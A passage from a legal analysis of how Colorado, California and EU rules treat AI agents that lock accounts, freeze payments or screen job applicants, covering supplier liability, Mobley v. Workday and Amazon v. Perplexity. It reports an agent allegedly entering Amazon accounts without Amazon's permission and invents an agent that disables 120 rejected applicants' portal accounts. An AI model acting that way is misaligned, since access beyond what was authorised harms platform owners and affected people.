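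The Court did not say how often a company must follow a score before the company "draws strongly" on it. It also did not consider an agent that produces no score and simply sets an applicant's status to "rejected". If nobody reviews that change, Article 22 applies even without the SCHUFA ruling. A CV summary that leaves out a forklift license is harder to classify. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, but a summary does not predict anything about the applicant, and the recruiter may not realize how much she relied on it.

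## When do security and fraud tools decide what happens to a person?

A security tool decides what happens to a person when its warning triggers an action that nobody reviews, such as disabling her account or freezing her money. Colorado's act probably excludes many of these actions, even when someone loses work as a result. California has no general exclusion for them. The EU's draft guidelines treat similar fraud tools differently depending on whether they affect loans, insurance or public benefits.

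### From a warning to a lockout

Suppose the warehouse employer hires the applicant after all, and she checks her shifts on her sister's laptop in another state. The employer's security agent reads the resulting alert, compares the login with her earlier ones, and concludes that someone has probably stolen her password. It then disables her account through the identity system, and she can't see her schedule or accept a shift until someone restores the account.

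Unlike the hiring agent, which assessed an applicant, the security agent assessed a worker's login. Nobody meant to make a decision about her job, but she may lose a day's pay as a result. Other defensive tools can have similar effects.

| Tool | Signal | Judgment or score | Automatic action | Effect | Possible appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Login from a new place and device | Password probably stolen | Disables the account | Worker misses a shift | Call to the help desk |
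| Fraud system | Large transfer to a new recipient | Probably fraud | Holds the payment | Customer pays her rent late | Request to the bank |
| Employee monitoring | Many files copied at night | High risk of data theft | Cuts off access and alerts a manager | Worker may lose her job | Explanation to the manager, if she learns of the score |
| Spam filter | Odd attachment from an unknown sender | Probably spam | Moves the application to junk | Recruiter never considers it | None, unless the applicant follows up |

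The spam filter's mistake is the hardest to challenge because neither the applicant nor the recruiter knows about it, whereas a locked-out worker at least notices that she can't log in.

Security and fraud tools can act without an AI agent. Microsoft's Defender security software can automatically disable a user's account when it detects certain attacks. Security staff can reverse this, but the user can't. In 2025, Microsoft launched an AI agent that used a language model to review companies' sign-in rules, but it only proposed new rules, and administrators had to turn them on. The word "agent" therefore doesn't reliably indicate which tools act without approval.

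An agent can gather evidence from several systems and then act using any tool the company permits. As in hiring, the permission settings determine whether a person sees the case before the agent acts. An employer could let its agent end a suspicious session but require approval before disabling the account.

### Colorado's exclusions for security and fraud

The Colorado General Assembly excluded security work in two ways. Firewalls, antivirus software and spam filters are on the list of technologies that are not ADMT. A separate provision takes some activities out of the definition of a consequential decision. It covers "activities relating to technologies used for":

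- cybersecurity, spam and robocall filtering, and system reliability
- controls against money laundering and terrorist financing
- compliance with economic sanctions
- fraud prevention, including identity verification.

The second exclusion matters more for agents, because a security agent that disables an account after a suspicious login is fairly clearly carrying out an activity relating to cybersecurity technology. Its owner can't rely on the list of technologies, since the agent is not a firewall.

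The security and fraud exclusions lack the limit on material influence that applies to routine scheduling and several other activities. Facial recognition for sanctions compliance qualifies for exclusion only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity, but the fraud exclusion has no matching restriction.

The fraud exclusion probably covers a retailer's voluntary fraud checks as well as controls the law requires. The exclusion ends with the words "required under state or federal law", but those words follow a list of examples and may describe only the last one, reporting controls.

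It is less clear how far "relating to" extends. A security incident can have three stages: the tool detects something, the company defends itself, and someone later makes a decision about the person involved. An employer could argue that the exclusion covers all three, so that dismissing a worker because of her risk score also "relates to" cybersecurity technology.

The exclusion covers more than detection, although a consumer advocate could argue otherwise. Scanning logins in the background is hardly a decision about a consumer's access to anything, so an exclusion for scanning alone would have almost no purpose. The lack of a limit on material influence also suggests that legislators expected some of these activities to affect people.

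The exclusion is probably best read to cover detection and immediate defense, such as disabling the account to protect the employer's systems, but not the later decision to dismiss the worker. Dismissal is an employment decision, and the employer should owe her a notice if the score materially influenced it. The employer could dispute this reading by pointing to the words "relating to" in the exclusion.

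Another provision gives this reading some support. The act does not require disclosures that would compromise legally required programs for cybersecurity, fraud prevention or sanctions compliance. This protection would rarely be needed if the act already excluded every decision connected with those programs. It would still be useful in some cases, such as when a lender explains an ordinary loan refusal in which a fraud check played a minor part.

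Employers could also stretch the meaning of "fraud". An agent that checks whether an applicant's identity document is forged is verifying identity, but one that treats gaps in a CV as signs of dishonesty is deciding whom to hire, and the employer shouldn't escape the act by calling this fraud prevention. Employers could stretch "system reliability" in the same way. An agent that deletes dormant applicant accounts to free up server space is doing maintenance, but if it chooses which accounts to delete by how promising the applicants look, it is screening them.

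Many lockouts, such as the loss of a gaming account, fall outside the act because they have nothing to do with employment, lending or any other subject it covers.

### Firewalls, spam filters and fraud checks in California

In California, firewalls, antivirus software and spam filters lose their exclusion if they replace human decision-making. A firewall that rejected job applicants by score, for example, would lose it. A spam filter that hides an application by mistake is a harder case. The recruiter would otherwise have read the application, so in one sense the filter has replaced her decision. But the filter classified a message without assessing the applicant's suitability, and the employer did not use it to choose whom to hire. The exclusion should therefore still apply after an ordinary mistake, but not if the employer tunes the filter to discard applicants it doesn't want.

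Fraud detection and identity verification are not on California's list of excluded tools, so a fraud tool is ADMT if it meets the main definition, and the company has duties if the tool makes a significant decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency notes that its definition of financial services is consistent with a state law that covers transmitting or exchanging funds. A system that refuses a customer's transfer without human involvement could plausibly be denying her a financial service.

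The bank could reply that a two-day hold only delays the transfer. The drafting history supports this reply, because the agency removed the words "access to" from the definition of a significant decision. But a bank that keeps the money for months has denied the service in any ordinary sense. The agency also removed insurance and essential goods and services from the definition, so a fraud tool that blocks an insurance claim or a grocery order is outside these rules.

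An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules would have let companies refuse an opt-out when they used the software for security, fraud prevention or safety, but the agency deleted that exception. Fraudsters shouldn't be able to opt out of fraud detection, so companies will presumably rely on a different exception, for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer.

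Companies can leave information out of the advance notice if it would compromise their ability to detect security incidents or resist fraud, as the National Law Review explains. They can also withhold such information when someone asks afterwards how the software reached its result.

California therefore protects the method and lets people challenge the result, but they have to start the process themselves. The agency deleted a proposed requirement to notify people after an adverse decision. A bank customer might have received the advance notice months earlier, among other documents, and may not connect it with her missing payment.

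The same package of rules requires certain businesses to complete annual cybersecurity audits, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Where applicable, these audits cover how a business monitors authorized users' activity, which gives employers a reason to watch their staff more closely. The package also requires a privacy risk assessment for some automated processing based on systematic observation of employees or job applicants. That assessment can expose a bad monitoring tool before it harms anyone, but it gives a worker no right to see or contest her score.

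### Credit, benefits and workers under the EU draft

The EU's AI Act has no general exemption for security tools. The European Commission's draft guidelines discuss AI used solely for cybersecurity, but only in the chapter on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and cloud computing. AI in that category is high-risk if it protects physical safety, so the Commission would classify an AI fire-alarm system in a cloud computing center as high-risk, but not a tool that only detects unauthorized access.

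An employer can't use this passage to exempt a tool that monitors its staff, because employment is a separate category with its own limits.

The Act's exception for fraud detection applies only to credit. AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The European Commission says that fraud detection must be the tool's main purpose, giving the example of spotting forged identity documents or altered bank statements. Such a tool is not high-risk even if the lender uses its output to assess the applicant's credit. A false alarm about a bank statement could lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage, and none of the Act's high-risk safeguards would apply to the tool that raised it.

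This exception conflicts somewhat with the draft's treatment of combined systems. An agent that both checks documents for forgery and estimates whether the applicant will repay is high-risk, because fraud detection is not its main purpose. The conflict arises when a lender connects a fraud tool to a separate credit-scoring agent. The rule on joint outputs could treat both as one high-risk system, while the passage on fraud would exclude the fraud tool. The fraud passage is more specific and should probably prevail if the fraud tool works independently, but the final guidelines ought to settle this.

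The high-risk category covers credit evaluation, so a bank's system that only freezes suspicious transfers is outside it even without the exception. Anti-money-laundering tools are usually outside it too, unless they are also meant to evaluate credit.

Fraud tools for public benefits get the opposite treatment. The European Commission considers an AI system high-risk if it flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even when a human case handler investigates every flag. It reasons that the flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. That reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to a bank customer whose wages are in a frozen account. The two cases are treated differently because of the Act's list of uses, although the harm to each person could be the same.

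The high-risk category for AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance has no fraud exception, although a fraud feature can fall outside it if it is really a separate system. But the draft leaves claims handling out of the category, so an insurer's agent that decides a medical claim is invalid would not be high-risk on this basis, even though the refusal might matter more to the patient than her premium does.

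The draft counts "employee risk profiling" as evaluating behavior, which is a high-risk use, but leaves out tools that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. These two statements are hard to reconcile for software that looks for data theft by staff, because it both profiles employees and protects company assets.

The word "exclusively" suggests a way to separate protecting assets from evaluating workers. Software that blocks a suspicious file transfer is protecting assets if nobody uses the alert for anything else, but software that keeps a running risk score for each worker and sends it to her manager is evaluating her. A worker may find it hard to prove which is happening, because the same alert can serve both purposes.

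The employment category can also apply to lockouts. The draft says that lengthy or frequent suspensions from a work platform may have the same effect as ending the working relationship. A courier locked out for a month, rather than an hour, loses her income. Classification depends on what the provider intended the system for, so an ordinary identity system does not become high-risk merely because it once locked someone out for too long.

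Most identity checks that use face recognition fall outside the high-risk biometric category. A system that compares a traveler's face with her passport photo only confirms who she is, so it is exempt. If it also searches a criminal database for her face, it becomes remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. Exempting simple verification makes sense if the aim is to limit surveillance, but it doesn't help someone whose face the system fails to match.

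The table applies the three sets of rules to the earlier cases.

| Case | Colorado | California | EU draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disables a worker's account after an odd login | Probably excluded | Usually not a significant decision | Usually not high-risk |
| Fraud system freezes a bank payment | Probably excluded | Covered if it denies the service without human involvement | Not high-risk |
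| Employer dismisses a worker over a risk score | Probably covered | Covered without proper human review | High-risk if the tool is meant to evaluate workers |
| Spam filter hides an application by mistake | Excluded | Probably excluded | Not high-risk |

In the EU, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions can fill some of these gaps if the decision affects the person seriously enough. But EU or national law can authorize such decisions, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example.

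### How often do these tools flag the wrong person?

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical case, 100 of every 100,000 logins come from attackers, and a tool catches 99 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 99 attackers and 999 honest users, so about 91 percent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A locked-out worker can therefore learn very little from a maker's claim that its tool is 99 percent accurate.

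In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. When a claimant's records didn't match her employer's, the system sent her questions, and if she didn't answer in time, it could find her guilty of fraud without human involvement. Many claimants never saw the questions because the system had posted them to online accounts they no longer used. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

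That figure is the share of accusations that were wrong, and it doesn't measure how many honest claimants the system left alone. It comes from the agency's own review, though an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. MiDAS used fixed rules rather than an AI agent, and an agent that read each claimant's records might have made fewer or different errors. The case is better evidence that a system can keep making the same mistake for a long time when the people it accuses don't know they need to reply.

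The EU draft treats benefit-fraud flags as high-risk only if an AI system produces them, and a program with fixed rules like those in MiDAS would not count as one.

### Speed and secrecy

Security teams have good reasons to want broad exclusions. Someone with a stolen password can copy files or move money within minutes, so if a person has to approve locking the account, the lockout could come too late. A law that required advance notice of each lockout would also warn the attacker.

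Secrecy matters for a similar reason. If a bank explains that it holds transfers above a certain amount to new recipients, fraudsters will send slightly less. Federal law also generally bars US banks from telling a customer that they have reported her transactions as suspicious, and Colorado's act does not require any disclosure that federal law prohibits.

These arguments justify acting first and explaining little, but not refusing to review the case afterwards. By the time the worker calls the help desk, her account is disabled and any attacker has lost access. A reviewer can then check whether she was at her sister's house without telling her which signal triggered the lockout.

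Companies can fairly object that appeals cost money and that attackers will use them too. The person asking for the account back may be the one who stole the password. An employer can ask a supervisor who knows the worker to confirm her identity. This is harder for a bank with millions of customers, which may have to rely on the same kind of automated identity check that failed the first time.

### Reviewing the effect without revealing the method

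A middle course would let the tool act immediately and keep its detection method secret, but require the company to tell the person what the tool did and review the case if she asked. California's rules come fairly close to this for significant decisions. Colorado's act contains most of the necessary provisions, but its exclusions for security and fraud probably prevent people from using those provisions after a lockout or freeze.

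The human review in the Colorado General Assembly's act would suit these cases well. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the software's limitations, the kinds of data it used and the main factors behind its output. The act doesn't require the company to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose. A bank could show its own reviewer why the system held a payment and tell the customer only that it suspected fraud.

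This approach works for the locked-out warehouse worker. The employer tells her that it disabled her account for security reasons and gives her a number to call. She explains where she was, her supervisor confirms who she is, and the reviewer restores the account. An attacker learns only that the lockout happened, which he already knew.

Timing makes the frozen payment harder. Colorado gives companies 30 days to send a notice after an adverse decision, and the act sets no deadline for the review. A customer whose rent is due on Friday needs an answer in a day or two. Any middle course for payments would need a much shorter deadline than the one Colorado uses for hiring and lending.

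A vague explanation may not be enough for the employee with a high risk score. If the employer says only that she is a security risk, she may not know to explain that her manager asked her to copy those files. Colorado's right to correct personal data wouldn't help much either, since it doesn't cover scores or predictions. The employer could tell her which event caused concern without revealing the threshold or the other signals it tracks. It should have to tell her before it dismisses her, because by then it has had time to investigate and no longer needs to act quickly.

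The spam filter is the one case where a broad exclusion makes sense. A company can't notify every sender whose message its filter rejects, and replying to real spam would confirm that the address works. An employer could instead confirm each job application it receives, so that an applicant who hears nothing knows to ask, and have someone check the junk folder before the vacancy closes.

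## Who is responsible when an agent runs on someone else's hosting or tools?

An employer that uses an agent to reject job applicants is responsible for those decisions, even if other companies supply every part of the agent. The company that sold the agent usually has duties too if it offered the agent for use in hiring. The responsibility of a company that only hosts the agent, or connects it to a database, is less clear. In Colorado it depends largely on how the company marketed its service and what it knew, while in the EU it depends more on whether the service is part of a high-risk system.

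### Six parties behind one rejection

In the warehouse example, one tool call changes an applicant's status to "rejected". Six parties may have contributed to it.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model performs in tests, but little about this employer | A customer's access to the model |
| Agent maker | The instructions, tools and limits it built in | Rejections without approval, by adding a check |
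| Agent host | Which customer runs the agent, and sometimes its logs and permissions | The whole agent, or its access to a tool |
| Connector maker | Which operations the connector offers, but perhaps not who uses them | An operation, by leaving it out |
| Owner of the applicant database | Which account changed which record | That account's access |
| Deployer (the employer) | The job, the applicants and the recruiter's instructions | Any single rejection, or all use of the agent in hiring |

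One company can have several of these roles. A cloud company might supply the model, the hosting and the connectors, and an employer might build its own agent from them. Nannini and colleagues explain that when the model and the agent come from different companies, EU law regulates the two products separately and gives each company its own duties.

The model maker usually has the most technical expertise, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone gives the model particular tools. The employer knows the tools but can't inspect the model. If the agent rejects a qualified applicant, the cause could be a weakness in the model, a vague instruction from the recruiter, or a connector that returned only the first page of her CV. Three different companies may hold the records needed to find out.

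Some suppliers don't know they are involved. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, that an agent may connect to a web service only while the agent is running. So the service's owner may never learn that a high-risk system relies on it.

### Colorado's rule for component makers

In Colorado, a company can be a developer without making a whole decision system. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of a developer includes anyone who makes a component that is "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision. But a component maker is not a developer if someone integrated the component into covered ADMT without the maker's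 actual knowledge.

A company that sells recruiters a connector with a ready-made "reject candidate" operation is probably a developer, but one that sells a general connector that can write to any database probably isn't, even if an employer's agent uses that connector to reject an applicant.

The "actual knowledge" standard favors component makers. Legislators wrote "knows or reasonably should know" elsewhere in the act, when defining which software updates count as material. They evidently understood the difference, so a court is unlikely to treat a component maker's strong suspicion as knowledge. This gives component makers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. But the maker of a small general-purpose part can't investigate every customer, and a company that sells a "reject candidate" operation would struggle to claim ignorance.

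The timing of that knowledge could also cause disputes. A connector maker might learn from a support request, a year after the sale, that a customer's agent screens applicants. The exception concerns integration "without the actual knowledge" of the maker, so the maker could argue that it stays exempt. That argument is reasonable if the maker sold the software once and no longer controls it. It is weaker if the maker runs the connector as an online service and then adjusts it for that customer, because it has knowingly configured the connector for hiring.

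It is also unclear what a component maker must do once it counts as a developer. Developers must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, training data, known limitations and instructions for human review. They owe this to each deployer of a covered ADMT "developed by the developer", but a connector maker has developed only part of the system and may never deal with the employer. A sensible rule would let the connector maker give the information to the agent maker, who could pass it on to the employer.

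There may be no developer. An employer that builds an agent only for its own use is a deployer, not a developer. If it uses a general model and a general connector, and neither supplier knows the agent is used for hiring, no one has to give the employer the documents a developer would owe. The employer must still notify the applicants it rejects, but it has to provide details of the software and its inputs only to the extent that a developer supplied them. An employer that built its own agent should already have most of those details.

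The act also affects who pays when a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law. Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and a developer is liable under this provision only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. A contract generally can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. But it may protect a developer that supplied the required documents if the customer used the product in a way the developer never intended.

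This division of responsibility covers only developers and deployers, so a host that is neither has no share under it, although the act leaves other state law in place.

### Article 25 and the companies behind a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act can move the provider's duties from one company to another. The European Commission explains that under Article 25 this can happen when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, as well as when it changes a system's intended purpose. A cloud company that sells someone else's recruitment agent under its own brand could therefore become the provider without changing any code.

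Schnurr thinks deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably count as a change of purpose. On that view, an employer that uses a general office agent to screen applicants becomes the provider. Colorado would treat the same employer only as a deployer.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, this help can include technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to law firm Cuatrecasas' update *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

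However, the supplier owes no such help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The same kind of statement can keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class in the first place. An employer that ignores the statement could take on all the provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to meet them.

Hosts and connector makers come under a different part of the article, paragraph 4. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The wording doesn't require the supplier's product to be AI, so it can cover hosting and databases that the state laws exclude. Suppliers that make tools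 publicly available under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the product is a general-purpose AI model. Schnurr notes that a web service anyone can use for free normally doesn't qualify for this exemption, because free access isn't an open-source license.

Read literally, paragraph 4 could require an agreement with every website an agent consults. Schnurr proposes limiting it to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get what it needed from its own suppliers. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they had accepted such uses.

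The proposal is practical, since nobody can negotiate a contract in the second before an agent runs a search. It would also suit large technology companies, some of which, including Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to the series that published the paper. But part of the proposal conflicts with the legal text. When legislators rewrote both paragraphs in July 2026, they kept paragraph 2's exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use but put no such exception in paragraph 4. A host that signs a contract to run a recruitment agent should therefore expect to cooperate, whatever its standard terms say about high-risk uses.

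Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the system's risks, the more information its supplier should have to give the provider. This is easier to reconcile with the Act. A company that only supplies computing power would have little to explain, while one whose software selects what the agent remembers about an applicant would have much more.

### Is agent hosting still "web hosting"?

A traditional web host stores a site's files and sends pages to visitors. Cloud companies now also host AI models and may add tools that extend what the models can do. A company that hosts agents can store their memory (information saved from earlier tasks), enforce their permissions and supply their connectors. Colorado's exclusion list fits some of these services much better than others.

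| What the host supplies | Closest item on Colorado's list | Does that item cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run the customer's agent | Web hosting | Arguable, because an agent is not a website |
| Storage for the agent's memory | Data storage | Yes |
| A model that selects or summarizes memories | Data storage | Probably not |
| Permission controls | Firewalls | Probably not |
| Connectors | Networking | Probably not |

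California's inventory law for state agencies lists identity and access management tools among its exclusions, but Colorado's act and California's privacy rule don't, so a host can't easily claim that its permission controls are excluded under either of those two. These controls usually aren't ADMT anyway, because they enforce the employer's settings without producing information that helps anyone judge an applicant.

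Memory is different because what the host retrieves can affect the agent's decision. Suppose the warehouse applicant also applied last year, and the agent's memory contains one note that she arrived late for an interview and another that the company had given her the wrong time. If the host's model retrieves only the first note, the agent may reject her because of it. In Colorado the retrieval service could itself be ADMT, since its output assists a judgment about her. In California it probably isn't, because the agent, not the memory service, replaces the recruiter's decision.

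Even a company that only provides hosting may count as a developer in Colorado. The exclusion takes web hosting out of the definition of ADMT, but the definition of a developer covers anyone who makes a "component" for a covered system and doesn't require the component to be ADMT. A host that advertises a package for AI recruitment agents could therefore be a developer. The host could argue that legislators were unlikely to exclude hosting in one definition and regulate it in another. This argument is convincing for a company that rents out computers for any purpose, but much less so for one that has configured memory, permissions and connectors for hiring.

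The best approach is to assess each service separately, as with a database that contains an agent. "Web hosting" should cover keeping a customer's program available, but the exclusion should not extend to everything else the host sells in the package. If the package includes a ready-made recruitment agent, the host is also an agent maker.

### Neutral intermediaries in EU law

EU law has also long limited hosting companies' liability for illegal material that their users send or store. This protection is easy to confuse with an infrastructure exclusion, but it is a different kind. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 justified it by describing the intermediary's role as technical, automatic and passive, meaning that the intermediary neither knows about nor controls the material.

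The Court of Justice developed this test in cases about online platforms. In *Google France* (2010), it asked whether Google's role in storing advertisers' messages was neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that eBay could lose its protection for offers it had helped sellers present or promote. But automation alone doesn't make a platform active. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that automatically indexing and recommending videos was not enough to show that the company knew about specific illegal ones.

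The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, now contains the protections. They differ by service:

- A conduit, such as an internet access provider, is protected if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information.
- A caching service is protected for temporary copies that it makes automatically to speed up delivery. Among other conditions, it must not alter them, and must remove them promptly when it learns that the original is gone.
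- A host is protected for what users store if it does not know that the material is illegal and acts promptly once it does. It loses this protection if the user acts under its authority or control.

An agent that messages an applicant with a rejection would fail the conduit test because it starts the message, chooses the recipient and writes the content. The network that carries the message could still pass. The test therefore helps identify which parts of an agent system are passive.

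The Digital Services Act's limit on liability for users' content does not decide whether automated-decision law applies, because a rejected applicant is complaining about a decision. A host can be a neutral intermediary for the files its customers store and still supply a service to a high-risk AI system. The AI Act expressly leaves the liability rules for intermediaries unaffected, so a company may have to consider both laws.

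In *Russmedia*, a judgment of December 2025, the Court of Justice held that a Romanian marketplace was itself responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in an advertisement someone had posted there, and could not use the hosting protection to avoid that responsibility. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace was responsible even though it removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint. The case involved no AI agent, and a marketplace that publishes advertisements has more influence over them than a cloud company has over a customer's database. But the judgment makes it difficult to argue that being a host is a general defense to data protection law.

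Colorado's exception for component makers resembles the EU's protection for hosts, because both depend on actual knowledge. The main difference is that an EU host loses its protection unless it acts promptly after learning of illegal material, while Colorado's act doesn't specify what an exempt component maker must do when it discovers how a customer is using its product.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on a software supplier's responsibility for hiring decisions concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

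The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that federal laws against employment discrimination could apply to Workday, which had argued that it was only a software vendor. Those laws cover an employer's "agent", meaning a person or company to which the employer has delegated a function such as hiring. The legal agent here would be Workday, not its software. The court held that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged such a delegation, because the software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". The court considered the use of software irrelevant because earlier cases had looked at the function and not at how the agent performed it.

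The court was concerned about a gap in responsibility. It asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not be liable for intentional discrimination because it wouldn't know about the design. If the vendor weren't liable as an agent either, it appeared that nobody would be.

In the order, the court also explained when a supplier is not responsible. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), the court said that a company selling spreadsheet software would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter applicants in a discriminatory way, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The court distinguished ordinary tools from decision software without using an exclusion list.

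In the warehouse example, this reasoning could make a company that sells a recruitment agent liable, but not one that sells an ordinary database. A general-purpose agent is a harder case because the employer has delegated screening to the software, but its supplier could say that it never agreed to take on that function. Workday could be in the position of either the recruitment agent's seller or the database's seller. Nannini and colleagues list its product among the systems that recruitment agents act on, and if another company's agent rejects an applicant through it, Workday's software may only be recording the result.

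The case is far from a final decision. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age-discrimination claim, although the standard at that stage was low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). She has also questioned Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws don't apply, calling it "odd" for a company based in the state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

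On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined.

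Both arguments have some force, because customers choose whether to turn on these features and how to configure them. Workday makes a weaker argument when it says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at any employer, so this is weak evidence about whether the features changed who succeeded. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates by age for similar applicants, with and without the software.

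### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns another party in the chain, the owner of the system on which an agent acts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer-access laws. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary browser and kept using it after Amazon objected. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for the customer with her permission.

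In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court temporarily paused the injunction later that month. The injunction was based on an early assessment of the case, so it did not settle whether a customer's permission is enough.

If Amazon's view prevails, an agent will need authority from both the person who uses it and the owner of the system it enters. The warehouse employer could tell its agent to update applications on another company's recruitment platform, and that company could still refuse the agent access. Platform owners could use this power to block agents that make poor decisions, but they could also use it to block competitors' agents.

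An agent's authority to enter a system is separate from responsibility for what it does there. A platform doesn't decide to reject anyone by admitting the employer's agent, and an applicant can't use Amazon's claim to challenge her rejection. But if the platform makes agents register and state their purpose, it will learn which ones screen applicants. In Colorado, it would then find it harder to claim that it had no actual knowledge that someone had built its software into a hiring system.

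## Which actions by agents would these laws have covered?

The laws in California, Colorado and the EU would cover most of what an agent does when it screens job applicants, even if it works entirely through a mailbox, a spreadsheet and a database. They would not cover the best-known agent accidents of 2025 and 2026, in which agents deleted data or lost money but made no decision about anyone's job, home or loan. Few public accounts describe agents making such decisions. The best-documented cases come from a San Francisco shop where an agent hired two workers and later recommended firing an employee.

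### An invented case with 400 applications

In this invented example, an employer advertises warehouse jobs and receives 400 applications in a shared mailbox. A manager tells a general-purpose agent to clear them and find 30 people to interview. The agent can use four tools, none of which contains AI: the mailbox, a spreadsheet, the applicant database and the system that controls accounts on the employer's job portal.

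The agent moves 250 applications to the junk folder because they don't mention warehouse work. It reads the other 150 and writes a score for each in the spreadsheet. It then marks the 120 lowest scorers as "rejected" in the database and disables their portal accounts. The manager spends ten minutes approving the remaining 30 for interview, or 20 seconds on each.

The table assumes that all the duties are already in force and that the supplier advertised the agent for any office task without excluding hiring. Each result depends on the quoted words.

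| Step | California | Colorado | EU AI Act and draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 250 applications to junk | Covered: "without human involvement" | Covered: an "action" relating to "selection" | High-risk: "filter job applications" |
| Scores 150 in a spreadsheet | Covered for the 120 whom nobody reviews: "without human involvement" | Covered: "scoring" | High-risk: "evaluate candidates" |
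| Marks 120 as rejected in a database | Covered: "replace human decisionmaking" | Covered: an "action" relating to "selection" | High-risk: "filter job applications" |
| Disables the 120 accounts | Probably not a separate decision: the rejection already "results in" the denial | Arguable: "access to" a job, against "cybersecurity" | Part of the same high-risk system, though not high-risk alone |
| Manager approves the last 30 | Probably covered: she did not "review and analyze" | Covered: "recommending" | High-risk: approval does not change the "intended purpose" |

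The exclusions for the spreadsheet and the database don't help the employer. Both tools only store what the agent wrote, so they can stay excluded in both states, but neither state's list of exclusions includes the agent.

The employer has a slightly better argument about the junk folder in Colorado, because the act excludes spam filtering. But the employer had invited these messages, and the agent moved them because of what they revealed about the applicants. An ordinary spam filter that hides an application by mistake is probably still excluded. Two applications could therefore end up in the same folder when only one of the applicants has a right to an explanation, and neither applicant would know whether she had that right.

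The 250 people in the junk folder may also be the hardest to trace. They have no score or "rejected" status, only a record that the agent moved a message. Colorado's act defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that materially restricts someone's selection for an opportunity, so the employer owes each of them a letter within 30 days. Including the 120 rejected applicants, the employer must send 370 letters. The act also requires it to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. If its mail system empties the junk folder automatically, the employer could lose the addresses before it sends the letters.

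The California employer has fewer duties after the decision. It must notify all 400 applicants in advance, but it need not write to the 370 who fail. Those applicants have to ask if they want to know how the software handled their data, and someone whose application went to the junk folder may not know that it has failed.

The laws differ most over the disabled accounts. In California, disabling an account is probably a separate significant decision only if it stops the applicant from seeking other jobs with the employer. Colorado's wording is wider because it covers any action about a consumer that "relates to" her access to employment. The employer could cite the exclusions for cybersecurity and system reliability, but the agent disabled these accounts because of the applicants' scores, and no login looked suspicious.

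The lockout could also breach Colorado's requirement to provide a "simple-to-follow process" for requesting more information after an adverse outcome. If that process runs through the portal, the rejected applicants can no longer use it.

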